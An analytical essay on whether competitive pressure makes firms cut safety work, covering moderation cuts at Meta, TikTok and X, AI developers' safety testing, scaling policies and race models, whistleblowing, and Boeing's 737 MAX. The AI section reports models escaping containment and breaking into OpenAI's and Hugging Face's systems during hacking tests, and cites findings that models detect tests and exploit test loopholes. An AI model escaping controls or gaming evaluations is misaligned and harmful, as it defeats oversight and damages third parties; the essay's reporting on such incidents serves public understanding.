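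In March 2026, Meta (2026) said it would rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement over the next few years. It had long paid companies such as Accenture to supply human moderators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still decide the riskiest cases, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

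By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Financial Times had reported that AI would handle 90 percent of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Hutchinson's headline refers to staff, but the Financial Times figure is a share of tasks and does not mean that Meta will cut 90 percent of its reviewers.

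Meta has also cut its own staff. The 8,000 jobs it announced it was cutting in May 2026 included some on its integrity teams, which deal with abuse and disinformation, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a critical article from the digital-rights network APC.

### TikTok and Google

TikTok cut or planned to cut safety staff in three offices in 2025. It laid off at least a dozen employees in Singapore in February, and its plan to close a Berlin moderation team of about 150 people led to strikes that summer. In August it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reported that more than 400 London trust-and-safety jobs were at risk. According to The Independent, TikTok told members of Parliament that most of the affected staff were not front-line moderators.

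TikTok cut about 300 more jobs in Dublin in July 2026, and others in Singapore and Malaysia. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was centralizing its workforce in a few hubs. The company did not attribute that round to AI. Elton reports that moderators in London were still fighting their dismissal in November.

Google's cuts are smaller or less well documented. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that YouTube, which Google owns, had one person left in charge of misinformation policy worldwide. A year later, Bloomberg reported that Google had cut fewer than ten jobs from a trust-and-safety group of about 250.

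### Hate speech on X

Several studies found more hate speech on X after the takeover. APC reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that derogatory terms for gay men became 58 percent more common and those for transgender people 62 percent more common. Such counts can include posts that quote an insult or whose writers use it about themselves.

A more careful study by Daniel Hickey and colleagues, published in PLOS ONE in 2025, examined English-language posts on Twitter from January 2022 to June 2023. After Elon Musk bought the company, the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50 percent higher than in the months before the purchase, and likes on hateful posts doubled. The increase included racist, homophobic and transphobic posts and lasted until at least May 2023.

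Hickey and colleagues said they could not attribute the increase to any particular policy. It began just before Musk took over, and in the following months X dismissed staff, readmitted banned users and changed who could buy a verified badge. Returning users who had been banned for hate would raise the count no matter how many moderators X employed. The slower response times are better evidence of the staff cuts' effect, although they could partly reflect a larger number of reports.

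### What Meta's and TikTok's figures measure

Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 said that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to about 0.09 percent, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Meta attributed part of the increase in violent content to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Zuckerberg had described a similar trade-off, and people who thought Meta removed too much would call the result an improvement.

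The newer AI systems may have eased that trade-off. In Meta's early tests, they caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports Meta's more general finding that its language models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and caught 10 percent more violations. One insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that the rollout was too fast for the oversight in place. Meta chose the tests and published only summaries, so outsiders can't tell which errors remain. For example, a model could miss more threats of suicide than people do, even if it makes fewer mistakes in total.

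The following figures are TikTok's own, from a letter it sent to a British parliamentary committee in April 2026 (TikTok, 2026). Committee members had complained in November 2025 that the company had not shared the data or the risk assessment behind its London plan.

| | October–December 2024 | October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 153 million | 175 million |
| Removed videos as a share of those published | 0.7% | 0.5% |
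| Misinformation videos removed | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Misinformation removed before anyone reported it | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Misinformation removed before anyone viewed it | 80.1% | 93% |

The last row is good news, because a false video that nobody has watched does no harm, but every percentage for misinformation covers only the videos that TikTok found. Suppose users upload 1,000 harmful videos. Software removes 792, moderators remove 8 more after users report them, and 200 stay up. TikTok can say that, of the violating videos it found, it removed 99 percent before anyone reported them. If it dismisses the moderators, that figure rises to 100 percent, even though the 8 reported videos now stay up too.

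The fall from 0.7 to 0.5 percent is just as hard to interpret, because users may have broken the rules less often or TikTok may have missed more violations. Someone independent of the company would have to check a random sample of published videos to find out which, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they repeated a random sample of pollution readings.

### Advertisers' response

Musk said in July 2023 that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Twitter had earned roughly $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, so a fall of that size would be a loss of more than $2 billion a year. Cutting 1,213 trust-and-safety jobs would have saved X about $240 million a year even if each job had cost $200,000. Advertisers also had other reasons to leave, including Musk's own posts, and nobody has measured how much of the loss the staff cuts caused. If they caused even an eighth of it, X lost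 money on the cuts.

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in August 2023, claiming that the group's research on hate speech had driven advertisers away and cost the company "tens of millions of dollars". A judge dismissed the case in March 2024. X's claim implies that advertisers respond to evidence of hate speech when someone collects and publishes it.

Meta has suffered no comparable loss. Its revenue grew by about a fifth in 2025, the year it ended fact-checking in the United States and began automating risk reviews. It sells ads to millions of mostly small businesses, many of which have no equally good way to reach their customers, so losing a few large advertisers would do it little harm. This is a problem for the idea that rents protect good conduct, because Meta's market power gives it the money to pay moderators but also means that it loses fewer customers when it cuts their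 jobs.

### Rival explanations

Debt and Musk's convictions explain the staff cuts at X better than competition does. Musk said in November 2022 that the company was losing over $4 million a day, and his purchase had added about $13 billion of debt. Many owners would have cut staff in that financial position. Musk also restored banned accounts, which the company's finances do not explain, but he had said for months that he considered Twitter's moderation a threat to free speech.

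Meta seems to have ended fact-checking more for political reasons than to save money. It announced the decision less than two weeks before Donald Trump, a longtime critic of Facebook's moderation, returned to the presidency, and Zuckerberg had called the election a "cultural tipping point". Fact-checking was also a small expense for a company of Meta's size. US politics is a much weaker explanation for TikTok's dismissal of moderators in Berlin and London.

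Higher interest rates probably contributed to the first round of cuts. American rates rose from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 percent in 2023. Investors became less patient with technology companies, and Meta and Google each laid off more than 10,000 people across all kinds of jobs. But the Federal Reserve began lowering rates in September 2024, before Meta's main changes and most of TikTok's.

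Meta had a new reason to save money by 2026, when it expected to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on data centers and other investments, according to Paul and Babu (2026), in *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*. SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026) describes a Reuters report that Meta was planning layoffs partly to offset such costs. People familiar with Meta's switch to AI moderation gave the Financial Times a similar reason for the switch and said it would save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the motive. A saving of $3 billion would cover only about 2 percent of the planned investment, so Meta's ability to afford its data centers can't have depended on moderators' wages, though a company looking for savings everywhere might still cut them.

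That would be a form of competitive pressure, but a different one from Shleifer's. Meta was racing other companies to build AI, which Zuckerberg considered essential, and moderation used money that could have gone to AI but brought in no revenue. Meta's rivals in social media did not force it to match their lower moderation costs.

Replacing moderators with software is not corner-cutting if the software does the work better. Meta said that it would deploy each new system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. Following that rule would sometimes require the company to stop, as it did elsewhere in its business. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that Meta explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent and handing their work to AI agents, then dropped the most aggressive part of the plan because the technology fell short. This makes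 it more credible that Meta responds to disappointing results, although managers can notice failures in ordinary office work more easily than a scam that nobody reports. It also shows that Meta planned ambitious cuts before it knew whether the software could do the job.

TikTok's trust-and-safety budget did not collapse, but the company probably spent less per video in 2025 than in 2024. It says it spent $2 billion on trust and safety in 2025, and its chief executive told the U.S. Senate in January 2024 that it expected to spend more than that in 2024. Figures in TikTok's letter imply that the number of published videos grew by more than a third between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025. Lower spending per video could reflect better software or thinner supervision. Financial distress is an unlikely reason, since Britain's trade union federation, the TUC, pointed out that TikTok's revenue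 in Britain and Europe had risen by 40 percent.

The case for competition as a cause is strongest for Meta's risk reviews, where the saving was mainly in time. Allyn and Bond name growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap as one factor behind the change, but this is the reporters' interpretation, and Meta said its aim was to simplify decisions. A feature that waits for review may reach users after a rival's version does, and the delay matters more when more rivals are working on the same idea. The same pressure applies to the safety testing of AI models before release.

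### Whether other firms copied X

X could not have forced its rivals to follow it the way Adams's tenth manufacturer forced the other nine, because X's cuts did not let it take its rivals' customers, and it lost many of its own. Some early layoffs elsewhere came too soon to be a response to X. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022, less than two weeks after Musk took over.

Managers may still have learned from X that a large platform could keep running with far fewer safety staff. There is direct evidence that Meta copied one of X's practices, because when it replaced its American fact-checkers with notes written by users, it said the approach had worked on X. TikTok announced a similar feature called Footnotes in April 2025 but kept its fact-checkers, so firms could adopt X's cheap method without dropping the expensive one. There is no similar evidence that Meta or TikTok followed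 X in setting staffing levels, and both attributed their later cuts to reorganization or better technology.

### What European rules preserved

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and to publish how many moderators they have for each EU language. The law seems to have protected some procedures. Meta announced internally that decisions about products and user data in the EU would stay with its European headquarters in Ireland when it automated risk reviews elsewhere. Meta also limited its first retreat from fact-checking to the United States.

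The EU's Digital Services Act has done less to protect jobs. In May 2024 the European Commission asked X for an explanation after the company's transparency report showed that it had almost 20 percent fewer moderators than in its October 2023 report, and that they covered 7 EU languages, down from 11. TikTok also cut staff in Berlin and Dublin while the Act was in force. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs affecting hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain as the two companies turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere.

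These cuts do not necessarily break the law, because the Act sets no minimum number of moderators. A platform can comply with fewer people if its software controls the risks well enough. This flexibility makes sense because the technology is improving quickly, but it requires regulators to measure the harmful content a platform misses, which the platform's own removal figures do not include.

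## Safety testing at competing AI developers

Before releasing a new model, an AI developer tests whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it deceives its users. The developer earns nothing from the model while the tests run, and a rival that releases first may attract the developer's customers and researchers. Developers also use their own models to write code and run experiments, so holding a model back can slow work on the next one.

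Suppose a new model would earn $50 million a week until a rival releases a better one, and thorough testing takes eight weeks.

| Time until the rival's release | Earnings without testing | Earnings with testing | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 weeks | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | 20% |
| 20 weeks | $1.0 billion | $600 million | 40% |
| 10 weeks | $500 million | $100 million | 80% |

Testing costs $400 million in every row, but the developer has less money left to pay for it as rivals get faster, much as Shleifer's owner does when the price falls. Testing takes as long for a model with few users as for one with a hundred million, so its cost does not rise in proportion to sales. This makes the irrelevance result less reassuring here.

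### Testing times at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days (Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one called this reckless (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The Financial Times based its report on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests with fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

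When asked about the report, OpenAI pointed to its safety framework, which it updated four days later. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Experts would still examine some risks in depth. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI also said that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

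Automation could explain much of the change, since a test that software runs overnight may be as good as one that took a person a month. A modest update also needs less testing than GPT-4 did. But the newspaper's sources said that tests had become less thorough, which automation alone would not cause. Their account is plausible evidence of pressure at one company. Testing times for each model, compared with rivals' release dates, would be much better evidence.

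### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Under the same framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

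This is the replacement effect written into company policy. The reasoning makes some sense for misuse, because a terrorist who can already get help from an unguarded model gains little from a second one. It makes much less sense for a model that might break out of its developer's own computers, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make that model safer. The last condition sets a minimum level of safety, but that minimum falls with the standards of the least careful developer. If every company adopted the clause, one reckless release could let all of them loosen their safeguards.

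Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if others do not. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, saying that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

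Adams made nearly the same argument about cotton manufacturers, but they were already in this situation. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not, and said it was preparing because the situation looked likely. It also said that its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons had been affordable, so any cost from a rival's lower standards was still a prediction.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new policy. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a company acting alone might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable intelligence agencies. A company with no competitors would still face the first and last of these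 problems.

An Anthropic executive emphasized competition, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that earlier versions had already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saw the change as abandoning many earlier commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favors honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

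The new policy still contains commitments about delay, which depend on where Anthropic stands in relation to its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and a clear lead | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall safety, delaying as needed |
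| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these rows covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to cut corners should be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to.

### Why a lead matters

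A lead in an AI race has some of the same effect as rents in an ordinary market, because a developer can use the lead to work on safety. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, formalizes this connection in a simple model, which Felstead (2025) cites in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

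Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake a leader that chooses *s*, the second team must cut its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth less than *s* − *Δ* to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* ≤ *Δ* / *e*

With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.3. If each team minds the other's success half as much, the leader can sustain 0.6. A bigger lead also allows more safety, which is the reasoning behind Anthropic's promise to delay only while it is ahead. The 2013 paper also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

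The model assumes one winner and one all-or-nothing disaster, while real developers release many AI systems and can learn from small failures. It shows what calculating teams would do under those assumptions, but it is not evidence of how people behave in a race. The laboratory experiments described earlier did not simulate such a race either.

### Pauses and restricted releases in 2026

OpenAI provides the best evidence that developers can still slow down despite competition. In 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. At about the same time, OpenAI found early signs that its next model, Astra,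 might be dangerously good at hacking.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the time of publication. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The company also extended its monitoring of models during training and testing. Staff must pause a run if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a serious alert, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported.

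OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model's activity uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity itself. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on the activity spends another $20 million on monitoring, and a rival that skips monitoring can run a fifth more activity for the same money. OpenAI accepted this substantial disadvantage before any law required it to.

OpenAI paused again after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until October 1. By November, frontier training ran without live internet access, and staff could halt a job's output within 35 seconds (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*).

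These pauses are evidence against the claim that no developer can slow down alone. But both followed failures that OpenAI could not ignore. A company whose model breaks into another business may face lawsuits and lose customers, so its liability share is unusually high. The pauses are weaker evidence that a developer would delay to prevent a future harm that would fall mostly on strangers.

They were also short. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which meant it needed stronger safeguards before release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). By September 11, customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that cannot serve all its customers may lose less by pausing, because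 it can use the idle chips to serve more of them.

Other developers have restricted products instead of pausing training. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. About two months later it offered the public a model of the same class with added safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes both companies as slowing some releases without stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the behavior that had made OpenAI's August pause necessary.

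### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer under pressure to release quickly has a reason to prefer a lenient evaluator, as polluting factories in Gujarat did. Until recently, a developer could also control what an outside evaluator published. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post.

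Outside evaluators' access had already begun to improve. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, including rules on conflicts of interest and disputes. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

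Two close competitors adopted the same costly form of scrutiny within about a month, which suggests that firms can copy good practices as well as bad ones. Anthropic makes a similar claim about its first scaling policy, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months. But the developers still choose their evaluators, as the factories did before the Gujarat experiment, and embedded evaluators can publish a warning but cannot stop a release.

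### How strong the general evidence is

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that more models can now distinguish tests from real use and more of them exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed however long testing lasts. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of their risk management remains voluntary. The report also warns that evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly while the systems improve quickly.

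*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. Races between developers or states tied for the highest severity score. On average, the experts gave such races a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody took further precautions. With practical precautions, the average fell to between 5 and 10 percent. These opinions do not show how much competition has changed any company's conduct.

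The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. All four compete in the same market, so competition does not force companies to adopt a single safety standard. Competition has not yet favored the careless companies either, since none of the three that failed makes the most capable models. But the leaders may be safer partly because they are ahead.

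### Calls for a common rule

If AI developers feel as trapped as Adams's nine manufacturers, they should want a common rule, and many people in the industry now say they want one. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

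Their employers have since made their own proposals. In September, after public warnings and resignations by AI researchers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be difficult. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

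Developers ask for a law partly because an agreement among competitors to delay products restricts output, which may break antitrust law. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage developers from cooperating on safety and recommends legal protection for joint testing and similar work.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The objection is that established companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. A $10 million assessment would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $10 billion, but half of revenue at one that brings in $20 million. A company's support for regulation is therefore ambiguous evidence of competitive pressure, since the company might instead want rules that hold back its rivals.

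Amodei's proposals target developers of the most advanced models, so most small companies would be exempt. The waiting period would delay whichever company had the strongest model and give others time to catch up, which is an odd thing for a leading company to seek if it only wants protection. Sacks's objection applies more to mandatory assessments, especially for a new company just reaching the frontier.

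On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported that they suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

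Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had paused in August. Similarly, electronic logs seem to have pushed some truckers to speed.

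## Employee refusal and whistleblowing as brakes

An owner who wants to cut corners usually needs employees to do it. For example, a mechanic might have to sign for work that nobody did, a driver to falsify a log, or an accountant to enter a false figure. Any of them can refuse, quit, ask for more money, warn a manager or report the firm to outsiders. Each of these makes misconduct more expensive or more likely to be punished.

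The firm in the earlier example saves $50,000 a year by cutting corners. Suppose it has 20 employees who each earn $50,000, and all of them would want 5 percent more to work for a firm they considered dishonest. The extra wages come to $50,000, which uses up the whole saving. But if the firm can find 20 equally good people who don't mind, it pays nothing extra, and the workers with scruples take jobs elsewhere.

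### What workers give up for a responsible employer

In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank asked Cornell students to imagine writing advertisements for the American Cancer Society or Camel cigarettes at the same salary. Eighty-eight percent preferred the charity, and the median student wanted about $15,000 more a year to switch. Hypothetical pay is easier to give up than real pay, so Vanessa Burbano offered real jobs in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016). She told a random group of freelancers on an online marketplace about the employer's social responsibility, and they bid about 44 percent less for the same work than freelancers who weren't told.

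The freelancers were bidding for a short job, and few people could accept a pay cut that large in a permanent job. A firm can also advertise its good works while skipping brake repairs, so the wage discount rewards good conduct only if workers know what the firm actually does.

Schneider, Brun and Weber combined surveys, laboratory experiments and labor-market data in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*. They found that work people consider immoral tends to pay more, and that people less troubled by it tend to take it. The extra pay costs the firm money but also leaves it with staff who are less likely to object to such work in the future.

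### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined who revealed known frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 19 percent of them, industry regulators 16 percent, and auditors and the media 14 percent each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose job is to police such companies, revealed 6 percent. In the final study, which covered 216 cases, employees revealed 17 percent, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

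Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive part of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14 percent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits.

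Without a reward, employees who report misconduct usually end up worse off. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee's name was known, the whistleblower lost the job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. In a broader survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a research nonprofit, 79 percent of American employees who had reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44 percent in 2017. Employees judged for themselves what counted as retaliation, and the sudden increase may partly reflect the upheaval of the pandemic.

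The cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, from 1996 to 2004, also exclude frauds that were never discovered. The same economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, so employees who know about misconduct probably stay silent much more often than they report it.

### Whether the threat of exposure deters misconduct

Berger and Lee explain that since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A whistleblower would receive between $2 million and $6 million from a $20 million penalty, but at most $450,000 from a $1.5 million penalty. The smaller award may not compensate an accountant who can never work in the industry again.

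The Dodd-Frank Act's whistleblower program covered all listed companies at once, leaving no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used differences in state law to form one. Some states already paid rewards for exposing fraud at companies whose shares their pension funds owned. The federal program changed less for employees of those companies, so any deterrent effect should have appeared mainly at other companies.

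The program reduced the likelihood of financial fraud by 12 to 22 percent, depending on the method, without significantly raising audit fees. Lee had earlier found that exposure to the state laws alone reduced that likelihood by 7 percent. Berger and Lee think managers tighten their controls to find and correct problems before an employee reports them. That makes sense, and it means a reward can deter fraud even in a company where nobody claims one.

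Complaints also seem to reduce later wrongdoing at the companies they concern. Jaron Wilde obtained government records of employees' complaints of retaliation from 2003 to 2010 and found less financial wrongdoing afterwards at the companies involved, according to a summary by a law firm that represents whistleblowers (Constantine Cannon's *New Study Finds That Whistleblowers Deter Corporate Malfeasance*). However, employees tend to complain when conduct is at its worst, so some of those companies would have improved anyway.

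Most warnings never leave the firm. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million employee reports to internal hotlines. Firms with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid about 20 percent less in settlements over three years. Frequent reporting may be a sign that employees trust their managers, and that trust could explain both results.

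All these studies concern money, which leaves records. An accountant can copy a false invoice, but a mechanic who thinks an inspection was rushed may have nothing to show a regulator.

### Truck drivers who refuse unsafe work

American truck drivers have some of the clearest legal protection for refusing. The Surface Transportation Assistance Act of 1982 forbids carriers to punish drivers for refusing to break a safety rule, or for refusing to drive when they reasonably fear that driving would cause serious injury and have asked the carrier to fix the problem. It covers owner-operators while they are driving. Drivers have 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement, back pay and up to $250,000 in punitive damages.

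Alphonse Maddin's case shows how slowly the law can protect a worker who refuses an unsafe order. On a freezing night in January 2009, his trailer's brakes locked and the heater in his truck's cab failed. After waiting about three hours for help, he left the trailer and drove off to get warm, although a supervisor had told him to stay with it. TransAm Trucking fired him. A federal appeals court upheld his reinstatement and back pay in 2016, more than seven years later, with one of the three judges dissenting.

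A carrier can also punish a driver by offering fewer miles instead of firing them, and a broker can stop offering loads. Since 2016, federal rules have prohibited carriers, customers and brokers from threatening drivers to make them break safety rules, but an owner-operator who gets no further loads would still have trouble proving why.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Truck drivers can see a bad brake for themselves, but thousands of people at Boeing each knew only a small part of the problem with the 737 MAX. In December 2010, Boeing's only large rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new plane, which would have taken years longer. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer for years, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets. The following month, Boeing's board approved the MAX, which put new engines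 on the old 737 design.

The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing had also told airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if that proved false. A safer system might have required more training, so engineers who proposed one threatened a central selling point.

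A 2020 report by the House transportation committee, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, shows that staff raised concerns. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the MCAS software could cope if one sensor failed. Earlier, a company test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing let some employees approve parts of the design on behalf of the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

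In June 2018, as Boeing was raising output to 52 planes a month, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged the head of the program to stop the line because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but the line kept running. Pierson later testified that when he told his superior the military would halt an operation for less, his superior replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization."

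A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. After the first, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. It grounded them only after the second crash, later than most other regulators. Boeing denied that the production problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash, and the design faults were enough to explain most of what happened.

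The employees' warnings failed because the people who received them had schedules to meet, and the FAA had left much of its checking to Boeing. Fear of losing the next order to its one serious competitor explains the managers' decisions better than financial distress does, since Boeing spent about $43 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and early 2019. A market with two sellers and large profits can therefore still produce strong pressure to cut corners.

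In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, though most of the money was compensation to airlines. By then Congress had extended whistleblower protection to aircraft manufacturers' employees and tightened the rules against pressuring people who act for the FAA.

These reforms had not fixed the factory by January 5, 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon. Workers had reinstalled it without its four bolts. The FAA capped production at 38 planes a month. It received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing in the first months of 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Employees had evidently been withholding concerns until a public failure made reporting them seem worthwhile. John Barnett, a former quality manager who had warned about defects in another Boeing jet, died by suicide that March while pursuing a retaliation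 complaint he had filed in 2017.

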